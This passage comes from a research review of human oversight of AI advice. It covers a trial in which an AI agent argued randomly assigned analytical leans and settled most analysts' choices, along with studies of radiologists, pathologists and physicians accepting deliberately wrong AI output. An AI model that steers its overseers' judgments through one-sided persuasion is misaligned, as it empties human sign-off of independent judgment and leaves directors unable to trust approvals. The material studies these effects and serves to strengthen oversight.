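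Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore tried to predict each recommendation from the leans on the four analytical choices alone. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who knew only the four randomly assigned leans, and nothing about the data or the analyst, could usually have predicted what the analyst would tell the board. The 82% is less reliable than the 86%, because the analysis was exploratory and there were only about three participants for each of the sixteen possible combinations of leans. But it is what one would expect if the choices largely determine the estimate and the estimate largely determines the recommendation.

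### Persuaded, or going along?

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent's lean on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

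The 52% may not have been deceiving themselves, because they were rating the recommendation, and the agent's direct effect on it was uncertain. A participant who compared her estimate with the board's threshold did take that last step herself. If she made a mistake, she misjudged how much the earlier steps had left her to decide.

The low number of mentions is also less serious than it sounds. An analyst who has to explain why she counted every farm equally will usually give a reason without saying who suggested it. She probably wouldn't mention the textbook she learned it from either. But most of these explanations would have given a director no sign that an agent had helped with the choices.

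Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Participants who were persuaded are like Peter and have reasons that concern farms, while those who went along are closer to Gail. Either group might repeat the agent's arguments, the first because the arguments convinced them and the second perhaps because they have no others. Some overlap with the agent's arguments would also occur without any influence, because there are a limited number of reasons to prefer difference-in-differences.

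The other results don't show whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. Participants who gave up a position after hearing the opposite case seem to have been persuaded, but they may have assumed that the agent knew better or not wanted to spend time arguing. Those who neither took a position nor asked for alternatives seem to have gone along, though a good argument may have convinced them without their saying so.

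An experiment could distinguish people who were persuaded by the agent from people who were just going along with it by varying the quality of the agent's arguments as well as the side it argued for. Persuaded people would follow good arguments more often than bad ones, while people who were going along would follow both about equally. In the farm study, the agent always made the best honest case it could, so the data don't allow that comparison.

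Even if every participant was persuaded, their choices wouldn't be independent of the agent, because the coin flips show that most of them would have accepted the case for the other option too. An analyst who is convinced by whichever argument she hears first has thought about farms, which is more than Gail did about nurse visits, but the agent still determines her conclusion.

### Better work, with someone else's choices in it

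A small group did the same task without AI. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The group was too small for these figures to be precise, but the gap is large enough that a manager would have good reason to give analysts the agent.

It also gives analysts good reason to trust the agent's code. That trust may then spread to judgment calls, where it has less support, because a record of writing correct code is little evidence that the agent can judge whether a cooperative should care more about its typical farm or its total harvest. Ordinary review won't expose the difference. Cornelißen points out that a review that looks only for errors can't find a lean toward one choice, because the choice isn't wrong.

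Neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor participants' level of trust in AI reliably reduced the lean's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture of expertise. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output.

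Both studies are small, and 50 people are too few to rule out that expertise helps somewhat. But the findings may also be compatible. An expert can recognise an invalid solution because something in it is wrong. Knowing how difference-in-differences works helps an analyst apply it correctly, but it doesn't help her notice that she would have been equally happy with levels adjustment.

Before he puts his name on an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. Most participants could probably have explained the choices, since the agent had supplied the explanation. Explaining how the conclusions might change would have been harder for anyone who had heard only the arguments for one option.

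### How much weight the 86% can bear

The biggest limitation is that the agent had instructions to take a side and argue for it. An ordinary agent might set out both options evenly, which would probably influence people less. Or it might pick one and write the code without mentioning the choice, which could influence them more. The trial tested neither, so the 86% could be too high or too low for everyday work.

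The participants also knew the method but not the field. They did one task, with synthetic data, for a fictional cooperative. An analyst who has heard that a clinic opened in the neighbouring district has a reason to resist the model's comparison group, but no participant had years of knowledge about Greenfields to draw on. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. People might defend their choices harder if someone's farm depended on the answer, although deadlines and other work might also make them defend their choices less.

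Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register such plans in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis makes the results look best, and registering late weakens that safeguard. The delay matters little here, because a 72-point effect is too large to depend on fine details of the analysis, and researchers who had adjusted the plan to suit the data would probably not have left the effect on the recommendation just short of significance.

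The 86% figure is evidence that an honest but one-sided argument can determine most of an expert's judgment calls, even when she has the data, the training and complete freedom to disagree. It is a much poorer guide to how often analysts defer at work.

### An agent with no assigned lean

Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran the agent 123 times without assigning it a lean. In 91% of the runs, it made the same five choices, each between two options. An agent choosing at random would produce any particular one of the 32 possible combinations about 3% of the time. Ordinary agents evidently have leans as well, even if they don't argue for them as hard. In ordinary use, the same agent would push nearly everyone the same way, whereas the coin flips in the trial pushed different participants in different directions.

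Human analysts disagree more than AI agents do, partly because they believe different things. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Teams that opposed immigration tended to measure the number of immigrants already in a country, include fewer countries and rely on a single survey question. Teams that favoured it tended to measure new arrivals or changes in arrivals. They also tended either to include more countries and combine several survey questions, or to use models that separate countries and years. When two AI coding agents received an anti-immigration belief as a starting point, neither agent's results shifted detectably.

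The agents didn't bend the analysis to suit the belief, which is reassuring. But the result also suggests that an agent may make its usual choices whatever its user thinks, though the comparison of methods covered only eight decisions. When human teams reach different results from the same data, readers can see that the judgment calls matter. If all the teams use one agent, that disagreement may disappear even though the judgment calls remain. 凤凰网 reports that the farm study's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and fear it could make safety reviews of AI systems less independent.

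### Formal and real authority

The organisational economist Nicolai Foss discussed the trial in a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, which *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) quotes at length. Foss uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. A manager may have the right to approve an investment, while the employee who gathered and analysed the information effectively decides. Foss puts the AI agent in the employee's place, though he notes that agents aren't subordinates with incentives in the usual sense.

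The distinction fits the farm study well. The participants had all the formal authority, and they used it on the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was uncertain. Much of the real authority lay in the four earlier choices, which coin flips largely decided.

Foss warns against reading the trial as proof that experts in general defer as often as its participants did. He also doesn't think deference is always bad, since an AI system may suggest better assumptions than the expert's own. He says oversight requires reviewers with enough expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable and enough independence of judgment to consider alternatives instead of accepting the AI system's framing. They also need effective authority, including time, information and freedom from pressure to approve.

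Foss thinks the trial bears mainly on independence. That seems right, because the participants knew the method, had the data in front of them and had no manager pushing them to approve. Most of the conditions the EDPS sets for meaningful oversight were in place, yet the agent still settled most of the choices. Foss adds that even a careful review may not be very independent if the reviewer had adopted the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence. That could be true of Peter's review of the nurse-visit report.

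Foss also asks how junior analysts will learn to compare methods if they routinely accept the ones an agent proposes. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who lost a skill they once had, these analysts might never learn to make the comparison. He thinks this depends on how an organisation arranges the work, because an agent that presents competing approaches may teach people more than an agent that presents a single persuasive recommendation.

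Foss also wants organisations to distinguish between several approvals and several independent evaluations. If three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI system, they may agree only because they started from the same premises. If each reviewer would have signed whichever option the agent favoured, the director learns no more about that choice from three signatures than from one.

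## How often do reviewers accept a model's mistakes?

Unlike the judgment calls in the farm study, many tasks have a correct answer, such as the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample or the diagnosis in a written patient case. On these tasks, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many accept it.

The share who accept it isn't enough, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. To measure the harm, researchers also need to know how people do without advice:

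added error = P(wrong answer | wrong advice) − P(wrong answer | no advice).

Suppose 30 of 100 analysts approve a wrong figure in a model's draft, but 10 of those 30 would have calculated the same wrong figure on their own. The draft misled the other 20. Some experiments compare people given wrong advice with people given right advice, rather than with people given no advice. This makes the harm look larger, because the difference also includes the benefit of right advice.

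### Doctors who received wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

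| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases with right suggestions would have missed this difference between the groups.

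Language models give doctors arguments as well as ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

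Three other physicians, who didn't know the group assignments, scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so the gap on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large, or nearly 30 points for the leading diagnosis. Some participants may never have seen the errors, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

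The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis and how many would never have found it. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless either. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

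### Pathologists with and without a countdown

Recording each expert's own answer first makes it easier to isolate the harm from a model's mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in the experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in each of 20 images without help, then again with the AI's help at least two weeks later. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

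The 38 cases in which an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one are about 7% of all assisted estimates. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammography results, which look far worse, because it includes estimates where the AI was right in the total. An expert could make this error only when her first assessment was right and the AI was wrong. If there were 140 such estimates (an invented number), the experts would have given up 27% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

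The AI may not have caused all 38 errors. No group made the estimates twice without help, and a person judging by eye may well give a different answer two weeks later. The AI also helped overall, because the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by predicting each expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The final estimate rose by 0.55 points for each one-point increase in the expert's first estimate, and by 0.44 points for each one-point increase in the AI's. Experts therefore gave the AI nearly as much weight as themselves. Some of the association with the AI's estimate would occur even if experts ignored it, because a good AI estimate should resemble an expert's second estimate of the same image. But the association remained, though weaker, when the AI was further from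 the truth than the expert had been.

For half of the images in each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't change how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which happened 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But these wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, 0.48 compared with 0.41.

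Nineteen errors in each condition are too few to rule out an effect of time pressure on how often errors occur, and working against a countdown isn't much like working through too many cases in a day. Earlier studies disagree about whether people rely more or less on automation under time pressure. More time would probably make a reviewer's worst errors smaller, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would make errors less frequent.

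### Errors that outlast the aid

In all of these experiments, participants could see the advice when they made the mistake, so they may simply have copied it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed the advice to test whether the mistakes would stop.

The participants diagnosed an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from pictures of dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells meant disease for half of the participants, and a majority of light cells meant disease for the rest. Everyone had to pass a practice round first. A simulated AI then labelled each picture "positive" or "negative". It was right on 50 of 60 pictures and wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light. Anyone who looked carefully could see that these ten labels contradicted the pictures.

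The first experiment had 169 psychology students. Those with the AI misdiagnosed 2.2 of the ten pictures on average, and those without it misdiagnosed 0.7. In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, the error rates on these pictures were 35% with the AI and 6% without it. Both groups then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. The people who had used it earlier still got 18% of the 40/60 pictures wrong, compared with 5% in the other group.

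This second phase also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. They had no correct answer, and the AI had never labelled any like them. Former AI users put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 pictures, while the others put 2.2 there.

In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who had the AI first got 37% of the 40/60 pictures wrong with it and 33% wrong after it was removed, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who first judged 40 pictures alone got only 7% of the 40/60 ones wrong, but 37% once they had the AI.

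An error that a participant still makes after the AI's help is removed is much better evidence of absorbed reasoning than an error made with that help. While the AI's label is on the screen, she may copy it without looking at the picture, or see that it contradicts the picture and defer to it anyway. Without the label, she has to produce the wrong answer by her own method. The extra errors on pictures with equal numbers of cells also suggest that she has learned something like a rule, since she can't be remembering the AI's answer to a picture it never labelled.

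Vicente and Matute consider another explanation, that people who have stopped examining the pictures need time to start again. This fits the second experiment, in which the error rate halved once the AI was gone, better than the third, in which it barely fell. But inattention should also have caused errors on the pictures with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, where the majority is just as small. People who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of those wrong after it was gone.

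The participants may have accepted the model's mistakes because they thought about the task, not because they were lazy. Someone who sees a mostly accurate system call the same kind of picture positive ten times might reasonably wonder whether she has misunderstood the rule. The model's mistake then becomes part of how she thinks about the task.

This is a problem for the origin test, which Farah passed because she reached her estimate before she opened the draft. Suppose she had spent the previous year reviewing reports in which the model always took its comparison group from a neighbouring district. She might now do the same, and because of her dated note, the idea would count as hers under the test.

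How long such habits last is less certain. The participants were students and online volunteers, the disease was fictitious, and participants worked without the AI immediately after working with it. Other studies show signs of the same effect, though. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task. In a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used.

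### Do warnings help?

An obvious remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with the same task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The true error rate was 17%. The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

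The table gives the error rates on the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
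| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warnings appeared very effective in the first two experiments. The third used the same message as the second, but it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made far more errors than people who worked alone.

The evidence on carry-over is also mixed. In the third experiment, after the AI was off, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had it, but the warned group didn't. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced carry-over, but this result is only suggestive because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. In the first two experiments, warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified the pictures with equal numbers of cells.

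Vicente and Matute also advise developers to state a system's error rate rather than its accuracy. The group told "20% wrong" made the fewest errors in the first experiment, but not significantly fewer than the group told "80% correct". The advice is easy to follow, but these data are weak evidence for it.

Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, the group with no information guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's guess. In the third, more than 80% of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors. But a reviewer can't work out which recommendations to doubt just from knowing that a system is sometimes wrong or from reading a warning in a manual.

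In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that pointed to particular cases. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

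The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for their reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. Qazi and colleagues think the cues could help preserve clinical judgment. The cues may have done so if a red light made a physician go back to the patient's symptoms. But a physician who dropped a recommendation just because the light was red would have deferred to three models instead of one, and might still have scored higher.

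### When people don't simply defer

People also reject or discount good advice from AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Other experiments suggest that the content of advice can matter as much as its source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's exercise. The teachers had a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the proposed mark was too harsh (the fair mark was 8). For the others, only one was right, so it was too lenient (the fair mark was 2). The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

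Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark when they thought an AI had given the original, and 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that this gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger for marks attributed to an AI. When the original mark was too lenient, the attribution made no significant difference.

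These teachers had a list that practically gave them the answer, yet their marks were still far from the fair one when a colleague had supposedly proposed the 5. The AI label made this somewhat worse in one direction. A reviewer who doesn't want to be swayed by a first draft therefore has reason to be careful with a colleague's draft too.

Harshness may matter because, as Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence." The teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but by a smaller margin when its mark was harsh. However, they gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have rated the AI more highly because they had just agreed with it.

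Prejudice can also influence which advice people follow. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. People overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed it when it matched ethnic stereotypes. An official who did this would be basing decisions partly on the applicant's ethnicity instead of the evidence, even though a manager might take the many overrides on record as proof of independent judgment.

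### Who is more susceptible?

Experience seems to help when the error is visible. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists did as well as the others with right suggestions and much better with wrong ones, so they were not just rejecting suggestions indiscriminately. The pathology results are harder to interpret because the measure of reliance on the AI counts good advice as well as bad. Reliance fell with each step up in experience, but Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced experts may reject accurate suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

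The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among those who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or felt less confident with technology. The uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them may not be real. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

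People who like AI may also rely on it too much. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Participants received guidance, supposedly from either people or an AI, that was right only half the time. Among those who thought it came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in people made no difference among participants who thought the guidance came from people.

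Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. But they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ in other ways. The teacher experiment is better evidence on this point because it varied only the label, and it found a modest effect in one direction.

People may also accept more mistakes the longer they use a model. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, people followed the AI's wrong labels more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, even though they had seen plenty of its mistakes by then. They were perhaps tired or had come to trust it. The advice in most of these experiments was wrong between a sixth and a half of the time, and someone who uses a model that is almost always right gets far fewer reminders to check.

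The number of bad reports that get through also depends on how often the model is wrong. To use invented numbers, if a model is wrong in 1 of every 100 reports and the reviewer accepts 80% of its mistakes, 8 bad reports in 1,000 get through. If it is wrong in 30 of every 100 and she accepts only 20% of its mistakes, 60 get through. The director is better off in the first case, although his reviewer is much worse at catching errors.

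People also defer more as an AI system's output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and explanations from the system don't consistently help. To check the output, Vicente and Matute's participants only had to look at a picture and the teachers only had to count right answers, but the analyst at the health authority would have to rebuild a comparison group from the hospital records.

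## When is agreeing with the model a bias, and when is it sound use of advice?

A reviewer who accepts a model's mistake may still have reasoned well, because following even a reliable model will sometimes lead her into an error she would have avoided alone. Counting the mistakes reviewers accept shows how much harm those mistakes do, but not whether the reviewers were biased.

Suppose the nurse-visit draft reports that readmissions fell by 10%, when the records support only 5%, and three reviewers sign it. The first is anchored by the draft's figure. She starts from 10%, tries some corrections, and stops at 9% because that seems close enough. The second defers to the draft unless something looks wrong, and he accepts it because he finds nothing odd. The third had already found a 5% reduction, but only from one hospital's records. She knows that the model used every hospital's records and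 has a good history with such questions, so she concludes that its figure is more likely to be right than hers. She has updated on good evidence, even though the figure she accepts is wrong.

Of the three, only the anchored reviewer has clearly made a reasoning error. Whether the deferring reviewer was sensible depends on how reliable the model is and how well he can spot problems.

### Collins's objection

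Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025) that researchers have confused these processes. He examines an experiment from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022).

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. The workers first practised on 15 students. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases for which this was true. In the 36 test cases, the workers saw the AI's prediction before answering, but the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions. On those eight, workers disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi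 and colleagues measured anchoring by agreement with the AI, so they concluded that extra time reduces it.

Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, since the researchers had told them it was accurate and then shown them that it was. He also points out that disagreement with the AI doesn't show whether a worker is adjusting away from an anchor or deferring until she sees a clear reason not to.

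The standard rule for an ideal reasoner shows how strong the first objection is. As *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it, she multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence:

odds after the advice = odds before × P(this advice | claim true) / P(this advice | claim false).

Suppose a worker thinks a student has a 30% chance of passing, or odds of 3 to 7, and the AI predicts a pass. If she believes the AI is right 85% of the time, both for students who pass and for students who fail, she multiplies her odds by 85/15. This gives 17 to 7, or a 71% chance of passing, so she should change her prediction from fail to pass. If she knew the AI was right only 58% of the time, the same calculation would give about 37%, and she should keep her original prediction.

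Rastogi and colleagues use this rule to define anchoring as giving the AI's prediction more weight than it deserves. But a worker who believed the 85% and reasoned perfectly would give the same answers as one who knew the true accuracy and gave the AI about five times too much weight. The effect of extra time is ambiguous too, because an anchored worker could use it to adjust further, a deferring worker to notice a problem, and an ideal reasoner to form a firmer opinion of her own and so give the AI's prediction less weight.

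In a second experiment, with 479 participants, the AI lacked three facts that the participants could see. Participants working alone were right 61.9% of the time, the AI 60%, and the four groups with AI help between 61% and 61.9%. The help made participants less accurate when the AI was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Rastogi and colleagues took the drop in accuracy as evidence of anchoring bias, but Collins notes that using imperfect information will sometimes make anyone do worse. To avoid the drop, participants would have had to ignore the AI in exactly the cases it got wrong.

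He is right that the label goes beyond the evidence, but this doesn't show that the workers updated well. Some may have been both misinformed and anchored.

### What data would separate the three

One way to isolate anchoring is to give people advice that they know is worthless, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt did this in four experiments, reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*. Participants moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless, even after the researchers accounted for how much participants meant to use it. This shift did not depend on the quality of the advice. Neither a good reasoner nor a person who defers to reliable sources would have moved, so anchoring on advice does happen. It remains unclear how much of people's movement towards a good model is due to anchoring.

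To find out, researchers would need to record each person's judgment before the advice, vary the model's reliability, and tell people accurately how reliable it is. The three processes predict different responses.

| Process | Advice known to be worthless | A more reliable model | Stronger evidence against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Still pulls the estimate | Pull stays about the same | Adjusts, but not far enough |
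| Deference unless something looks wrong | Ignored | No change once the model is trusted | No change until a problem is noticed, then rejection |
| Updating | Ignored | Moves further towards the advice | Moves less |

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then received an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

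People changed their confidence most when the AI contradicted a firm view, less when they were undecided, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm view. An ideal reasoner who treated the AI as a separate source of fixed reliability would move more when undecided than when nearly sure of the opposite. If the AI's announcement multiplied her odds by four, she would go from 50% to 80% in the first case, but only from 5% to 17% in the second. She would also become more confident when the AI agreed with her, whereas the participants, on average, stopped moving after the AI announced "Over 21" once they were already about 62% sure of it.

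People seem to have treated the recommendation more as a condition to satisfy than as evidence to weigh. Someone who thinks the person is probably over 21 already meets that condition, so they have no need to change their belief. Kovach and colleagues found that a rule roughly like this, in which people move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits the recommendation, predicted the average answers better than a weighted version of the ideal rule. They don't claim to have identified the psychological process, and they warn that when people don't know how reliable the advice is, there is no single ideal response, because the ideal depends on what people assume about its reliability. But the patterns also appeared among participants who had received details of the AI's accuracy.

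Reviewers can also anchor on their own first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes many experiments in which people gave advice less weight than it deserved. One explanation is that they stayed too close to their first estimates. A reviewer who barely changes their estimate after seeing the model's may therefore be just as anchored as one who starts from the model's estimate and barely adjusts it.

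### Radiologists who had a better reader beside them

Agarwal and colleagues compared 227 professional radiologists with an ideal reasoner. The radiologists estimated from chest X-rays how likely patients were to have various conditions, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study judged the estimates against the assessments of a panel of five specialists.

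In one study, an AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to them but were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and fell when its predictions were uncertain. More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists were doing a poor job of combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

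To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the ideal rule. It uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists' d was 0.88 and their b was 0.26, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by less than two.

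Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help, but Agarwal and colleagues show that this mistake alone can't make decisions worse than they would be without AI. The harm came from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply those odds by four, to 16 to 1, and raise her estimate to 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds almost no information and she should stay near 80%.

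This mistake can even make people revise their estimates in the wrong direction. If a tenth of patients have a condition, an AI prediction of 30% for one patient looks like evidence for it. But to a radiologist who already thinks the chance is 60%, the same prediction may be a reason for doubt, because the AI gave a lower estimate from the same image. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

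Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given how these radiologists behaved. They found it best to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who could. Sign-off usually relies on this last arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to generative AI. Their system was an image classifier that gave only probabilities, and people might give more weight to a model whose output includes arguments for its conclusions, whether or not that is warranted.

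### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Collins thinks people move too far from good advice more often than they stick too closely to it. He cites a review of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But a team can do worse because the person follows the AI too rarely or in the wrong cases.

A person can lose by following an AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses. It defines reliance as how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. It then compares her results with those of an ideal reasoner who follows the AI equally often but picks the best cases in which to do so. The gap between them is her "discrimination loss". The loss from reliance itself is whatever the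 ideal reasoner loses by having to follow the AI too often or too rarely.

The usual definition of over-reliance counts every acceptance of wrong advice, so it doesn't separate bias from sound use of advice. A reviewer might follow an excellent model in only half of the cases where they disagree, which is too rarely, and still accept some of its mistakes. By this definition she over-relies on the model, but telling her to be more sceptical would make her decisions less accurate.

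This distinction also explains a pattern Collins noticed in the second student experiment. The conditions that made workers follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often, so overall accuracy barely changed. The workers trusted the advice less but had not become much better at telling good advice from bad.

### What an approval adds

The value of a signature also depends on the reviewer's ability to tell sound analyses from faulty ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a model's analyses are right, and that a reviewer who judges them approves 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 analyses, she approves 855 sound ones and 30 faulty ones, so about 96.6% of the analyses she signs are right.

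Now suppose she defers in 80% of cases, approving whatever she receives, and judges the rest.

| Reviewer | Sound analyses approved | Faulty analyses approved | Chance that an approved analysis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges | 855 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 96.6% |
| Defers in 80% of cases | 891 of 900 | 86 of 100 | 91.2% |
| Always defers | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% |

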